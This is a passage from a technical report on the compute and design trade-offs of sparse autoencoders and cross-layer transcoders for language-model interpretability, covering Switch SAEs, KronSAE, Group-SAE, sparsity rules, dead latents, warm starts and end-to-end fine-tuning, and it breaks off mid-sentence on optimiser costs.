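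That would be 9% of an H100's peak speed or 28% of an A100's, and Zhuo and colleagues don't name the chip they used. If they used A100s, the slower hardware accounts for about two-thirds of the remaining gap on a multiplicative scale, because an H100's peak speed is about 3.2 times an A100's. GPU-hours from different projects are therefore hard to compare unless the chip is known.

The gap for Llama may be larger than it looks. *CLT-Forge* does not state whether the timed run switched to sparse decoding when L0 fell below 100. If it did, the last two-thirds of training needed very little decoder arithmetic, and the run took nearly 20 times as long as expected from the remaining FLOPs.

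FLOP counts are almost useless for predicting running time when decoding is sparse. Zhuo and colleagues' formula, which still counts the encoder's gradient as dense, implies that training the Qwen CLT with sparse decoding takes about 35 H100-hours at 50% utilisation. The measured step time implies 4,900 GPU-hours, 140 times as many.

Memory speed doesn't seem to explain this gap either. An H100 would take about 1.3 milliseconds at peak speed to do its share of the arithmetic for a batch, and about another millisecond to read its slices of the active decoder vectors once. Even with several such reads in the backward pass, the total is far less than the measured 281 milliseconds. Much of the remaining time probably goes to selecting latents, sorting them by layer and running many small routines one after another.

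Training the Qwen CLT on fewer GPUs could be cheaper. The CLT needs at least 12 H100s to hold its weights and optimiser averages, and more for gradients and the batch. Spreading it over 128 GPUs finishes training sooner but leaves each one very little work per step. A run on 32 GPUs would probably take longer but use fewer GPU-hours.

Sparse decoding also makes running the subject model a larger share of the total compute. The timings appear to exclude the compute used to run Qwen, which generates activations during training. To get well-mixed batches, Zhuo and colleagues kept at most 512 tokens from each text and discarded the rest. Assuming each text had 4,096 tokens, Qwen had to process eight tokens for every one used, which would take nearly 300 H100-hours at 40% utilisation. That is small next to 4,900 H100-hours, but many times the 35 that the CLT would need under ideal conditions.

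A team can get a much better estimate by timing its own code at full size. Running a hundred of the fastest Qwen steps would use about 1.3 GPU-hours, and an estimate scaled up from them would include the time spent on the network, memory traffic and small routines. With TopK, steps take about the same time once the number of active latents has settled. With JumpReLU, the team also needs to time some steps from late in training, when fewer latents are active.

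## Dictionary designs that need less computation

Changing the dictionary's structure can reduce both the computation in the encoder's forward pass and the memory for the dictionary's parameters, neither of which sparse kernels reduce. These changes usually lower quality somewhat, and almost all the evidence on them comes from subject models with fewer than 3 billion parameters.

### Sending each activation to one small dictionary

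In *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024) split a dictionary into several smaller SAEs, called experts. A router scores the experts for each activation, and only the highest-scoring expert processes it. If the router sends the activation for "Dallas" to an expert that mostly handles geography, the chip doesn't compute the latents for Python code. The router and experts are trained together, with an extra loss term that encourages the router to send each expert about the same number of activations.

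With $n$ latents divided among $E$ experts, training takes about

$$C_{\text{switch}} \approx 6\left(Ed + \frac{2nd}{E}\right)$$

A Switch SAE with $n$ latents split among $E$ experts, trained on activations of dimension $d$, needs about $12nd/E + 6Ed$ FLOPs per token, compared with $12nd$ for an ordinary SAE. The $6Ed$ term is the router's compute, which is negligible with eight experts, so the saving is almost eightfold. Mudide and colleagues report a largest saving of 128-fold, for 128 experts and 24,576 latents, but their formula gives 96-fold because the router takes a quarter of the compute.

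On layer 8 of GPT-2 small, Switch SAEs had lower reconstruction error than ordinary TopK SAEs at equal compute, and the error kept falling as experts were added. Each expert in this comparison was as wide as the TopK SAE, so eight experts together had eight times as many latents and needed eight times the memory for parameters. In a separate sweep with 32 active latents, Switch SAEs often matched a TopK SAE's error with around a tenth of the compute.

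At equal width, Switch SAEs were consistently worse than TopK SAEs, though mostly better than two older designs. Very small experts are probably part of the reason. With 128 experts, each has only 192 latents, so a dictionary with an L0 of 128 has to activate two-thirds of the latents in the chosen expert.

Reconstruction quality fell less with eight experts. On one layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) rose from 3.9% to 4.5%. On the MLP outputs of layer 8 in GPT-2, it rose from 21.8% to 26.7%. The larger increase on MLP outputs is discouraging for circuit tracing, because transcoders have to predict those outputs. However, these results are for SAEs, and a Switch transcoder might behave differently.

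The experts also learn duplicate latents. "Texas" comes up in texts about geography, sport and law, and if those texts go to different experts, each expert needs its own "Texas" latent. Mudide and colleagues found that 5% to 10% of latents had a near copy (a decoder vector with a cosine similarity above 0.9), compared with practically none in a TopK SAE. A researcher who suppressed one "Texas" latent could miss its copies on tokens that went to other experts. Mudide and colleagues mention this as a possible problem, but they did not test steering or circuit tracing.

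*Beyond Redundancy* (2025) reports far fewer near copies when at least two experts process each activation. A further change, feature scaling, cut the share of near copies by more than half at an L0 of 16. However, running two experts of the same size instead of one doubles the dictionary's compute, which cancels part of the saving.

The FLOP formula also assumes dense arithmetic. With sparse kernels, an ordinary SAE needs about $2nd$ FLOPs per token. A Switch SAE with eight experts and dense arithmetic needs $1.5nd$, a quarter less. A team that already has sparse kernels gets the eightfold saving only if it also uses them inside each expert.

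The design may be most useful on large clusters. If each expert has its own chip, each activation only needs to be sent to one chip. Mudide and colleagues expect this to speed up training considerably, but their measured savings are in FLOPs.

### Building latents from shared parts

A factorised encoder computes a small set of intermediate values and combines them into a larger set of latents. Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, call their version KronSAE. It divides the encoder into $h$ groups, each with $p$ values of one kind and $q$ of another. Every pair of values $u$ and $v$ within a group produces one latent, so there are $n = hpq$ latents in all. The latent's activity is

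$$\sqrt{uv} \quad \text{if } u > 0 \text{ and } v > 0, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

TopK then selects the most active latents as usual. A latent can be active only if both its parents are, roughly like a logical AND. In one group, a parent responded to comparisons ending in "-like", to compass directions and to spirituality. Pairing it with other parents produced a separate latent for each of the three.

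The encoder's forward pass computes $h(p+q)$ values instead of $hpq$, which cuts its cost to a fraction

$$\frac{p+q}{pq}$$

of the original. Eight values produce 16 latents when $p$ and $q$ are both 4, which halves the cost. When $p$ is 1 the fraction is slightly above 1, so there is no saving at all. This is worth knowing because Kurochkin and colleagues describe KronSAE as on par with an ordinary TopK SAE at early and late layers when $p$ is 1, with small changes in quality for other settings. Their main result is a reduction of more than 40% in encoder FLOPs for a loss of less than 1% in explained variance.

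Halving the encoder's computation cuts the total for a dense training run by about 20%, because the encoder accounts for two of the five large matrix products. With sparse kernels, the saving approaches half, because the encoder's forward pass is nearly all the remaining arithmetic. Memory falls by only a quarter in either case, because the decoder is still full-size.

The result also depends on the activation function. At 32 active latents, KronSAE explained 81.4% of the variance with TopK, slightly more than the 80.9% of an ordinary TopK SAE. With JumpReLU it explained 79.0%, compared with 81.3% for an ordinary JumpReLU SAE. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both use JumpReLU for their cross-layer transcoders, so they might lose more explained variance if they adopted KronSAE's design.

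The latents scored higher on automated tests of interpretability and showed less absorption. Absorption occurs when a latent for a general concept stays inactive on a case that a more specific latent covers, such as when a latent for words starting with L stays inactive on "lion".

Kurochkin and colleagues tested dictionaries of up to 65,536 latents on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma 2 2B. The whole project took about 330 days on one H100, or 7,900 H100-hours. Training a single SAE with 16,384 latents on Gemma 2 2B takes around 7 H100-hours, so only a group that trains very many dictionaries could save more compute than such a search uses. Other groups can use the published design without repeating the search. They can also combine it with Switch SAEs. In tests with eight experts, the factorised encoder matched the ordinary one in most settings and beat it in some.

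*fmxcoders* (2026) applies a similar idea to crosscoders, which handle several layers at once. It replaces both the encoder and the decoder with low-rank factors that the layers share. This can reduce the number of parameters, but the main purpose is to make each latent represent the same feature at every layer, which the reconstruction loss of an ordinary crosscoder does not require.

### One dictionary for several layers

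Neighbouring layers of a language model have similar residual streams, because each layer adds only a little to the previous layer's output. In *Group-SAE*, Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) therefore trained one SAE for each group of similar layers. They measured the average angle between the activations of every pair of layers, merged the most similar layers into groups, and chose the smallest number of groups that kept the layers within each group similar enough.

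If producing the activations costs $A$ and training one SAE costs $T$, then using $G$ groups for $L$ layers saves a fraction

$$1 - \frac{A + GT}{A + LT}$$

Ghilardi and colleagues report that sharing SAEs between layers saves 42.5% of compute for Pythia 160M, 53.3% for Pythia 410M and 53.7% for Pythia 1B. The formulas for SAE and subject-model compute give 40%, 54% and 53%, so the reported figures look right. The reported figures exclude the last layer, which was too different from the others to share an SAE. Counting a separate SAE for that layer lowers the calculated savings to 37%, 52% and 50%.

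The grouped SAEs had an FVU about 1.5 percentage points higher than separate SAEs. Replacing a layer's activations with the grouped SAEs' output also raised the model's prediction loss by about 0.6 percentage points more than using separate SAEs did. Automated interpretability scores were about the same. Grouping also leaves fewer latents to label, because there are fewer dictionaries.

Instead of grouping layers, a team could use the reduced compute to train a narrower SAE for each layer. Ghilardi and colleagues tried this and found that the grouped SAEs had 3% to 6% lower FVU at equal compute. A team could also keep the full width and train each layer's SAE on fewer tokens, which seems a fairer test. Each grouped SAE was trained on 1 billion activations drawn at random from its layers, so a group of several layers supplied only a few hundred million from each. Grouping saves compute only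 because it reduces the total number of training activations, and the paper does not test the same reduction with separate SAEs.

The method probably doesn't carry over to transcoders. Two neighbouring MLP blocks may receive similar inputs but compute different things from them, so a shared transcoder would need at least a separate decoder for each block.

### Cheaper substitutes for cross-layer transcoders

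Most of a CLT's parameters are decoder vectors, so designs that need less computation share them, replace them or leave some out. Lindsey and colleagues tried two ways of sharing the vectors.

In an incremental CLT, each latent has one encoder vector and one decoder vector at every layer. Its activity at a layer is the running total of what its encoders have produced up to that point:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell} \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} a^{\ell'}$$

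An incremental CLT sums the latent activations before decoding once per layer, so it needs the same arithmetic and has the same number of parameters as PLTs of the same width. For Qwen3-8B-Base with 32,768 latents per layer, it would have 9.7 billion parameters instead of a standard CLT's 94 billion, and its weights and optimiser averages would fit on two H100s instead of twelve. Its activations still take up more memory than those of PLTs because all the layers must train together.

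On GPT-2 small, incremental CLTs performed about as well as PLTs with a similar number of parameters, so the sharing seems to remove the CLT's advantage. Adding a linear skip connection raised their performance to that of full CLTs. This is promising, especially because incremental CLTs had about 20% fewer parameters than full CLTs by the usual formulas. Lindsey and colleagues were still investigating the result when they published.

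Their other version, a tied-weight CLT, gives each latent a single decoder vector for all the layers it writes to, which also removes most of the parameters. To work well, it needed a learned scale and offset for every target layer, so each pair of layers still required its own calculation and the FLOPs did not fall. It did no better than the incremental version.

#### Conflicting results on skip connections

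A skip transcoder adds a linear map from the MLP block's input straight to the predicted output:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\mathrm{dec}} f(x) + b + W_{\mathrm{skip}}\, x$$

The skip connection's matrix has $d^2$ entries, which adds only 3.5% to the parameters of a transcoder with 16,384 latents on Gemma 3 1B. It handles the linear part of the MLP block's behaviour, so the latents don't have to. It might also replace some of a CLT's cross-layer decoders. If a "Texas" latent writes to the residual stream at layer 5, the skip connection at layer 9 reads that vector and adds a transformed copy to layer 9's output. The latent then affects layer 9 without a decoder vector for that layer.

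Lindsey and colleagues found that skip connections lowered the reconstruction error of PLTs on GPT-2 but did not improve their replacement scores, and made them worse at most sparsity levels. They attribute this to skip connections also passing on the errors of dictionaries at earlier layers. Everything the linear map gets right lowers reconstruction error, but only the part that comes from latents raises the replacement score.

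Google DeepMind reported that skip connections improved reconstruction for both PLTs and CLTs on Gemma 3. On one prompt for Gemma 3 1B, they also reduced the number of latents needed to account for a given share of the influence in the graph.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because both groups found lower reconstruction error and disagree only about the graphs, which they measured differently. Lindsey and colleagues averaged replacement scores over 260 prompts, while Google DeepMind counted latents on a single prompt. A graph can concentrate its influence in fewer latents and still lose much of it to error nodes. The subject model may matter too, because Lindsey and colleagues found a net advantage for skip PLTs on Llama 3.2 1B, though a smaller one than for full CLTs. Skip connections may help on newer models and not on GPT-2. Google DeepMind released its transcoders both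 with and without skip connections, so anyone can compare their replacement scores on Gemma 3 without training anything.

#### Leaving out connections

A CLT could also have fewer cross-layer connections. Lindsey and colleagues suggest limiting how many layers ahead a latent can write, or allowing cross-layer connections only for some layers or for a random subset of latents, but they list this as an open question. If each latent in the Qwen CLT wrote to at most eight layers, including its own, the dictionary would have about 40 billion parameters instead of 94 billion, but the effect on the quality of the graphs is unknown.

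Existing CLTs could show which connections to remove. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* measures the share of each latent's decoder norm that goes to later layers in open CLTs for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. If a latent's share is near zero, removing its cross-layer decoders would probably have little effect.

In an extreme example, *Chessformer* (2026) trained a CLT on only the fourth and fifth layers of a chess-playing transformer, partly because of limited compute. The CLT needs two encoders and three decoders. Its reported reconstruction error was just 1.6%, but a dictionary for two layers can't trace a computation from input to output.

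### Spending more compute for repeatable latents

Some recent designs use more compute to get a better dictionary. If a team trains the same SAE twice with different random seeds, many of the latents come out different, which makes it hard to know whether a latent reflects the subject model or an accident of training. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, address this with ConSDL. They remove the encoder and solve an optimisation problem for every activation:

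$$\min_{a \ge 0} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|x - W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,a - b\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i$$

The solver takes 30 steps to find the active latents and 5 more to correct their activities, which the sparsity penalty makes too small. Training updates the decoder only after these steps. A separate penalty discourages similar decoder vectors among latents that are active together.

On Pythia 160M with 12,288 latents, training took 10.45 microseconds per token on an H100, compared with 1.05 for a TopK SAE. After training, encoding a new activation took 22 times as long as with the TopK SAE. The extra time hardly matters at this scale, because training on 500 million tokens takes an hour and a half instead of nine minutes, excluding the time spent running the subject model.

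The published FLOP counts fit the formula

$$C_{\text{ConSDL}} \approx \left(142 + \frac{2n}{B}\right) nd$$

per token, where $B$ is the number of tokens in a batch. (This formula is derived here from the steps of the method.) The $2n/B$ term comes from comparing all pairs of decoder vectors once per batch, and it becomes a problem for wide dictionaries. For an SAE with a million latents on Gemma 2 2B, trained on 4 billion tokens in batches of 4,096, ConSDL would take about 4,400 H100-hours at 40% utilisation, compared with 87 for an ordinary SAE. Batches of 131,072 would bring this down to about 1,100. Comparing the pairs less often would also help.

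In return, the latents are more repeatable across training runs. Choi and colleagues trained each dictionary with three seeds and matched the latents between runs. Averaged over two language models and two vision models, matched decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and the activations of matched latents had a correlation of 0.78. These are 17.6% and 35.9% higher than the average of six SAE designs, but only 1.9% and 13.3% higher than the best of the six on each measure. ConSDL was no better overall at concentrating the information needed for a classification task in one or five latents.

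The comparison used equal widths and equal data, so five of the six other designs trained with only about a tenth as many FLOPs as ConSDL. The sixth, MP-SAE, chooses its latents in several steps, as ConSDL does, and used more than 80% as many FLOPs. Training one of the other five for ten times as long might close part of the gap. ConSDL is also harder to use for circuit tracing, because attribution graphs use encoder vectors to calculate how one latent affects another, and ConSDL has none.

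*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) takes a similar approach but keeps a learned encoder, which it runs for five steps. Each step corrects the previous choice of latents using an extra matrix. For a million latents, this matrix would have a trillion entries if it covered every pair. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) also solves for each activation separately, using 200 steps. Its running time was similar to that of SAEs up to about 1,000 latents and rose sharply above 10,000.

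### Savings and costs compared

Most of the savings in the table are measured in FLOPs or parameters, which can be poor predictors of running time. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) compares its design with a CLT by wall-clock time, because the CLT's extra decoders make it impossible to match both width and parameters. Skip transcoders are the only design here that has been trained for a subject model much larger than Gemma 2 2B, but their effect on graphs has been reported only for small models.

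| Design | Saving | Largest subject model | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch SAE | About 8 times fewer dictionary FLOPs with 8 experts | Gemma 2 2B, one layer | Higher error at equal width; 5% to 10% near-duplicate latents on GPT-2 |
| KronSAE | Over 40% fewer encoder FLOPs | Gemma 2 2B | Under 1% of explained variance with TopK, more with JumpReLU |
| Group-SAE | 43% to 54% of total FLOPs, excluding the last layer | Pythia 1B | About 1.5 points of FVU |
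| Incremental CLT | Parameters and FLOPs of PLTs with the same width | GPT-2 small | No better than PLTs unless it has skip connections |
| Tied-weight CLT | Most decoder parameters, but no FLOPs | GPT-2 small | No better than an incremental CLT |
| Skip transcoder | Might replace some cross-layer decoders | Gemma 3 27B; graphs compared only up to 1B | No better replacement score on GPT-2 |
| CLT for two layers | All connections to other layers | A chess transformer | Cannot trace a whole computation |
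| ConSDL | None; training takes about 10 times as long | Pythia 160M | Cost per latent rises with width at a fixed batch size |

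## Training methods that waste fewer runs and latents

The estimates so far cover a single training run and count every latent in the dictionary. In practice, a team may need several runs to reach the sparsity it wants, and some latents die during training. If a team makes $R$ full-size runs that cost $C$ each, and a share $\delta$ of the $n$ latents in the final dictionary is dead, each working latent costs

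$$\frac{RC}{n(1-\delta)}$$

When a dictionary takes five training runs and 41% of its latents are dead, each working latent requires 8.5 times as much compute as it would with one run and no dead latents. The number of runs and the share of dead latents both depend heavily on the rule that decides which latents are active.

### Reaching a target L0

The oldest sparsity rule is an L1 penalty on the latents' activity, which Templeton and colleagues used. A team chooses the penalty's weight $\lambda$ but learns the resulting L0 only by training. For their L1 baselines on GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues swept 20 combinations of five penalty weights and four learning rates. The penalty also shrinks the activity of latents that should be strongly active, which makes the reconstruction worse.

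JumpReLU avoids the shrinkage by penalising the number of active latents, but a plain penalty still needs a search over $\lambda$. For *Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind used a version with a target, $L_0^*$:

$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L_0^*}\,(L_0 - L_0^*)^2$$

The pressure from this penalty fades as L0 approaches the target. If one more active latent would lower the reconstruction loss by $g$, training should settle at roughly

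$$L_0 \approx L_0^*\left(1 + \frac{g}{4\lambda}\right)$$

which is always above the target. (This estimate is derived here and treats L0 as an average.) Zhuo and colleagues set a target of 360 for a JumpReLU CLT on Qwen3-8B-Base and ended up with 452. Raising $\lambda$ would close some of the gap, but they found that many latents die if L0 falls too quickly, so finding a good weight took repeated runs.

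SAEs for a single layer seem easier to tune. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a set of Qwen3 SAEs that all used the same penalty weight, with a target L0.

With TopK, the team sets the number of active latents (L0) directly, so it doesn't have to search for it. However, every token gets the same number, which Gao and colleagues think is probably suboptimal. BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch, so difficult tokens can use more latents. Cross-Layer TopK fixes the total for each token but ranks the latents of all layers together, so difficult layers can use more.

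| Rule | What the team sets | L0 after training | Trial runs needed to set L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | Penalty weight | Unknown in advance | Several |
| JumpReLU, plain penalty | Penalty weight | Unknown in advance | Several |
| JumpReLU with a target | Target and penalty weight | Somewhat above the target | Few or none if a known weight works |
| TopK | Active latents per token | Exact | None |
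| BatchTopK | Average over a batch | Exact in training, can change in use | None |
| Cross-Layer TopK | Active latents per token, all layers together | Exact | None |

BatchTopK chooses which latents to keep by ranking them across a large mixed batch. People usually apply a finished dictionary to one prompt at a time, so they replace the ranking with a fixed threshold for each latent, which can change L0. When Zhuo and colleagues did this for a CLT, L0 fell from 360 to 289 and FVU rose from 26.98% to 29.04%. They had set each threshold by taking the lowest activation at which the latent was selected in each batch, then averaging over only the batches where it was active. A latent tends to be unusually strong in those batches, so the thresholds were too high, especially for rare latents.

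A different calibration might avoid much of this loss. After training their TopK SAEs, He et al. chose a threshold that kept the average number of active latents at the intended value. This method would at least prevent the drop in L0, but it needs testing on CLTs.

Circuit tracing can also tolerate an L0 that misses its target, because software prunes the graph afterwards. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that L0 in training should be about 5 to 10 times the number of latents wanted after pruning. For most purposes, then, an L0 of 452 instead of 360 does not justify another full-size run, though it does complicate comparisons between dictionaries.

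One training run can sometimes produce an SAE that works at several sparsity levels. A TopK SAE gets substantially worse when used with many more active latents than it had in training. Gao and colleagues fixed this by adding a second reconstruction loss, computed with four times as many active latents and given one-eighth of the weight. The resulting SAE worked at every sparsity level they tried, but was slightly worse at the original one.

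TopK still requires tuning the learning rate. Gao and colleagues tuned it on small dictionaries and extrapolated to larger ones. The largest learning rate at which training converged scaled as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of latents, so a dictionary 16 times as wide needs about a quarter of the learning rate.

### JumpReLU and TopK on cross-layer transcoders

In November 2026, Zhuo and colleagues compared four rules on Qwen3-8B-Base, using the same width and number of training tokens for each. The replacement scores are averages over the same 100 prompts.

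| Rule | L0 | FVU | Dead latents | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 41.2% | 0.589 |
| TopK in each layer | 360 | 27.64% | 3.0% | 0.577 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK, with thresholds | 289 | 29.04% | not reported | 0.578 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 3.2% | 0.617 |

JumpReLU left about 486,000 of the CLT's 1.2 million latents dead, which explains only part of the CLT's poor reconstruction. By the width exponent that Zhuo and colleagues measured, losing this many latents should raise FVU from 27.1% to about 29.3%, and the higher L0 should then lower it to about 28.5%. The actual FVU is 32.2%, so the surviving latents also seem to have been less useful.

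Most of the improvement in FVU comes from using TopK, and ranking latents across layers lowers it by only another 0.6 points. But cross-layer ranking raises the graphs' replacement score by 0.04, whereas TopK in each layer scores slightly below JumpReLU. Cross-layer ranking also makes reconstruction worse in the last nine layers.

Lindsey and colleagues found in 2025 that JumpReLU was the best rule for CLTs on GPT-2. The Qwen result conflicts with this less than it seems to, because the 2025 ranking used replacement scores and its TopK CLTs had a fixed number of active latents in each layer. JumpReLU also beats that version of TopK on replacement score in the Qwen experiment, partly because its L0 is higher. Lindsey and colleagues had only early results for ranking latents across layers, which they called competitive with ordinary TopK.

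The other likely reason is tuning. Lindsey and colleagues used Anthropic's sparsity penalty, and warn that its settings interact with the learning rate and that bad combinations leave many latents dead. Searching for good settings takes little compute on GPT-2, but each run on Qwen takes 4,900 GPU-hours or more, so four extra trials would add at least 19,600. Zhuo and colleagues used the same learning rate for JumpReLU as for TopK, which may have put JumpReLU at a disadvantage.

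JumpReLU doesn't always produce dead latents. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports results on artificial data with known features, using SAEs with 4,096 latents. In the largest setting, JumpReLU had no dead latents in any of three runs, while BatchTopK had between 178 and 217. JumpReLU may therefore work as well as Cross-Layer TopK for a team with the budget to tune it, but Cross-Layer TopK looks like the safer choice for a team with the budget for only one large CLT run.

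### Keeping latents alive

An inactive latent usually gets no gradient, so the main loss can't revive it if its encoder vector drifts to a direction where other latents always score higher. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died when they trained SAEs with 2 million latents on GPT-2 small and took no steps to prevent this. They attribute most of the improvement in their SAEs to two changes.

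Tied initialisation starts each latent's encoder vector parallel to its decoder vector, so the latent initially responds to the same direction it writes. The two vectors can then move apart during training. The method adds no compute, but He and colleagues point out that it doesn't suit transcoders, because their inputs and outputs have different distributions.

The other change is the auxiliary loss for dead latents, called AuxK. It takes the error $e = x - \hat{x}$ left by the live latents and asks the highest-scoring dead latents, typically 512 of them, to reconstruct it as $\hat{e}$. The full loss is

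$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\,\|e - \hat{e}\|^2$$

Gao and colleagues estimate that the AuxK loss adds about 10% more compute, because with sparse kernels most of the compute goes to the encoder's forward pass, which AuxK shares with the main reconstruction loss. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), AuxK adds little compute only if decoding is sparse.

The auxiliary loss usually saves far more than 10%. In *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), standard SAEs trained without it on three layers of Qwen3-8B had 61% to 83% dead latents, compared with less than 1% in the main experiments, which used it. At 83% dead, training takes nearly six times as much compute per working latent as it would with no dead latents. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) reports a similar effect for SAEs on text embeddings from Google's Gemini. With 64 active latents, the loss cut the number of dead latents from 2,713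 to 38 out of 9,216. With 256 active, only about 374 were dead even without the loss, probably because more latents receive a gradient from each example.

A team can use this effect by starting with many active latents and gradually reducing the number. He et al. lowered it from 4,096 to the final value over the first 10% of training. They rarely had a problem with dead latents when they used this schedule, and they didn't use an auxiliary loss. Without the schedule, some latents stayed inactive until halfway through the run. Zhuo et al. combined a similar schedule with AuxK and got about 3% dead latents in their TopK CLTs without tied initialisation.

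JumpReLU dictionaries often use a pre-activation loss instead, which pushes inactive latents towards their thresholds. For the transcoders in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, it was

$$3 \times 10^{-5} \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(\theta_i - z_i)\,\|v_i\|$$

where $z_i$ is a latent's score before thresholding and $\theta_i$ is its threshold. Lindsey and colleagues warn that this loss can keep latents active without making them useful. A low count of dead latents is therefore weak evidence of a good dictionary unless reconstruction improves too.

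The number of dead latents also depends on how long a team waits before calling a latent dead. Gao and colleagues waited 10 million tokens. A latent for a concept that occurs once in 100 million tokens has a 90% chance of staying inactive for that long, even if it works perfectly. AuxK would then train it on unrelated errors. Dictionaries meant to find very rare concepts probably need a longer window.

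Lindsey and colleagues recommend tracking a moving average of how often each latent is active, because this gives an earlier warning than waiting for latents to stop activating. On a CLT, stopping a bad run after a tenth of its tokens would save thousands of GPU-hours.

### Starting from an existing dictionary

A new dictionary can start from one that is already trained. Google DeepMind did this for Gemma 3's chat models, which are base models trained further for conversation. It took the SAEs trained on each base model and fine-tuned them on conversations containing real user prompts and Gemma's own replies. This sped up convergence, made the intended sparsity easier to reach, and let researchers compare a latent before and after the chat training.

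Google DeepMind also built its CLTs and crosscoders from single-layer dictionaries. Simply joining these gave many duplicates, because a concept such as "Texas" often has a latent in several layers. To reduce duplication, the team selected latents layer by layer, from first to last. Each time it selected one, it excluded the latents in later layers whose encoder vectors were most similar to the selected latent's decoder vector. The team then trained the combined dictionary with a high target L0, lowering it to the final value over 50,000 steps, or about 205 million tokens.

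Starting a crosscoder from single-layer dictionaries reduced the running time, because single-layer dictionaries train faster and are easier to run in parallel. Google DeepMind doesn't say by how much. In one crosscoder, the decoder vectors ended training fairly similar to their starting values. The team interprets this as evidence that the single-layer latents were good approximations, but it could also mean that training didn't change the vectors enough to find better ones.

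The saving may be smaller for cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). A single-layer transcoder supplies one decoder vector per latent, whereas a CLT latent for the 26-layer Gemma 3 1B has 13.5 on average. Working from the first layer up also keeps the earliest copy of each concept, which might make CLTs more likely to skip later steps. Nobody seems to have tested this. A fair test would compare graphs from a warm-started CLT with graphs from one trained from scratch.

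### Several widths from one run

Matryoshka training, named after Russian nesting dolls, produces several dictionaries in one run. The latents have a fixed order, and the first $m$ of them must reconstruct the activation on their own, for several values of $m$:

$$\sum_{m} \|x - \hat{x}_{1:m}\|^2$$

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) uses nested (Matryoshka) groups that give working dictionaries at one-eighth, one-quarter, one-half and all of the full width. Training these four separately on the same number of tokens would take 1.875 times the dictionary compute of training the largest alone. One Matryoshka run saves up to 47% of that compute, minus a little for the extra reconstructions, but it saves nothing for a team that only wants the widest dictionary.

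The nesting can also improve the latents, since the early ones are trained to work without the later ones. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* tested this on Qwen3 4B by looking for latents that detect particular two-token phrases. Matryoshka and ordinary TopK transcoders detected the phrases equally well, but the phrase appeared in the selected latent's strongest example 21.7% of the time with Matryoshka training and 2.6% without it. Google DeepMind used Matryoshka training for the SAEs in *Gemma Scope 2*, which let it take the first latents from each layer when building multi-layer dictionaries. Lindsey and colleagues list Matryoshka CLTs as an open question.

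### Training on the subject model's predictions

A small reconstruction error can still change the subject model's predictions a lot. End-to-end training addresses this by inserting the reconstruction into the subject model and penalising any change in its output, measured by the KL divergence (how far two sets of probabilities differ). The method requires two forward passes and a backward pass through the subject model, so it can't use cached activations or stop the subject model at the layer under study. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, calculates that for six SAEs on a middle layer, the compute spent on the subject model can be up to 48 times higher.

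Karvonen's alternative is to train normally and use the combined loss only for the last 25 million tokens:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\right)$$

The factor $\alpha$ is the ratio of the two losses, recalculated for every batch so that each contributes equally and there is no new weight to tune. The fine-tuning removed 20% to 50% of the increase in prediction loss caused by the SAE. On Gemma 2 2B, it usually matched or beat full end-to-end training in about half the time, although it did worse at 20 active latents. For an SAE with 16,384 latents, the fine-tuning would take around 13 minutes on an H100, based on the formulas for SAE and subject-model compute, compared with 7 hours for the main training on 4 billion tokens.

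In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) kept the SAE fixed and adapted the language model to it. They used LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the model's layers, and trained these on 15 million tokens. This removed 30% to 55% of the increase in prediction loss caused by inserting the SAE. The method reached the same loss 3 to 20 times faster than full end-to-end training on Gemma 2 2B and 2 to 10 times faster on Llama 3.2 1B, although end-to-end training eventually did better on Llama.

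These savings are relative to an alternative that uses a great deal of compute. Karvonen found that fine-tuning the SAE worked slightly better than LoRA, and that combining the two added little. LoRA also changes the model itself, so an explanation of the adapted model might not apply to the original. LoRA is more useful when several SAEs work together. When Chen and colleagues inserted seven SAEs into Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA reduced the prediction loss from 7.83 to 2.78, which is still far above the model's normal loss.

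Better predictions don't necessarily lead to better graphs. Karvonen expected the fine-tuning to help circuit analysis by shrinking the error nodes. When Lindsey and colleagues tried it on a set of skip transcoders for GPT-2, the KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20 and the FVU hardly changed, but the replacement score worsened from 0.723 to 0.705. They suggest that the reconstruction loss may have needed more weight. Until someone finds a version that works, a group that mainly wants attribution graphs can skip the fine-tuning.

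### Faster optimisers and fewer tokens

*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) reports that training with Muon, an optimiser that evens out the size of each update across directions, converges up to five times faster than training with Adam. An earlier paper on the same design, *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025), gives a range of two to ten times. Both papers used models with fewer than a billion parameters, and bilinear autoencoders multiply pairs of intermediate values, so the results may not carry over to ordinary SAEs.

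Muon also takes more compute per step. Its usual form needs five rounds of matrix multiplication for each weight matrix, which comes to about $40nd^2$ FLOPs for an SAE. Relative to the training arithmetic for a batch of $B$ tokens, this adds a fraction

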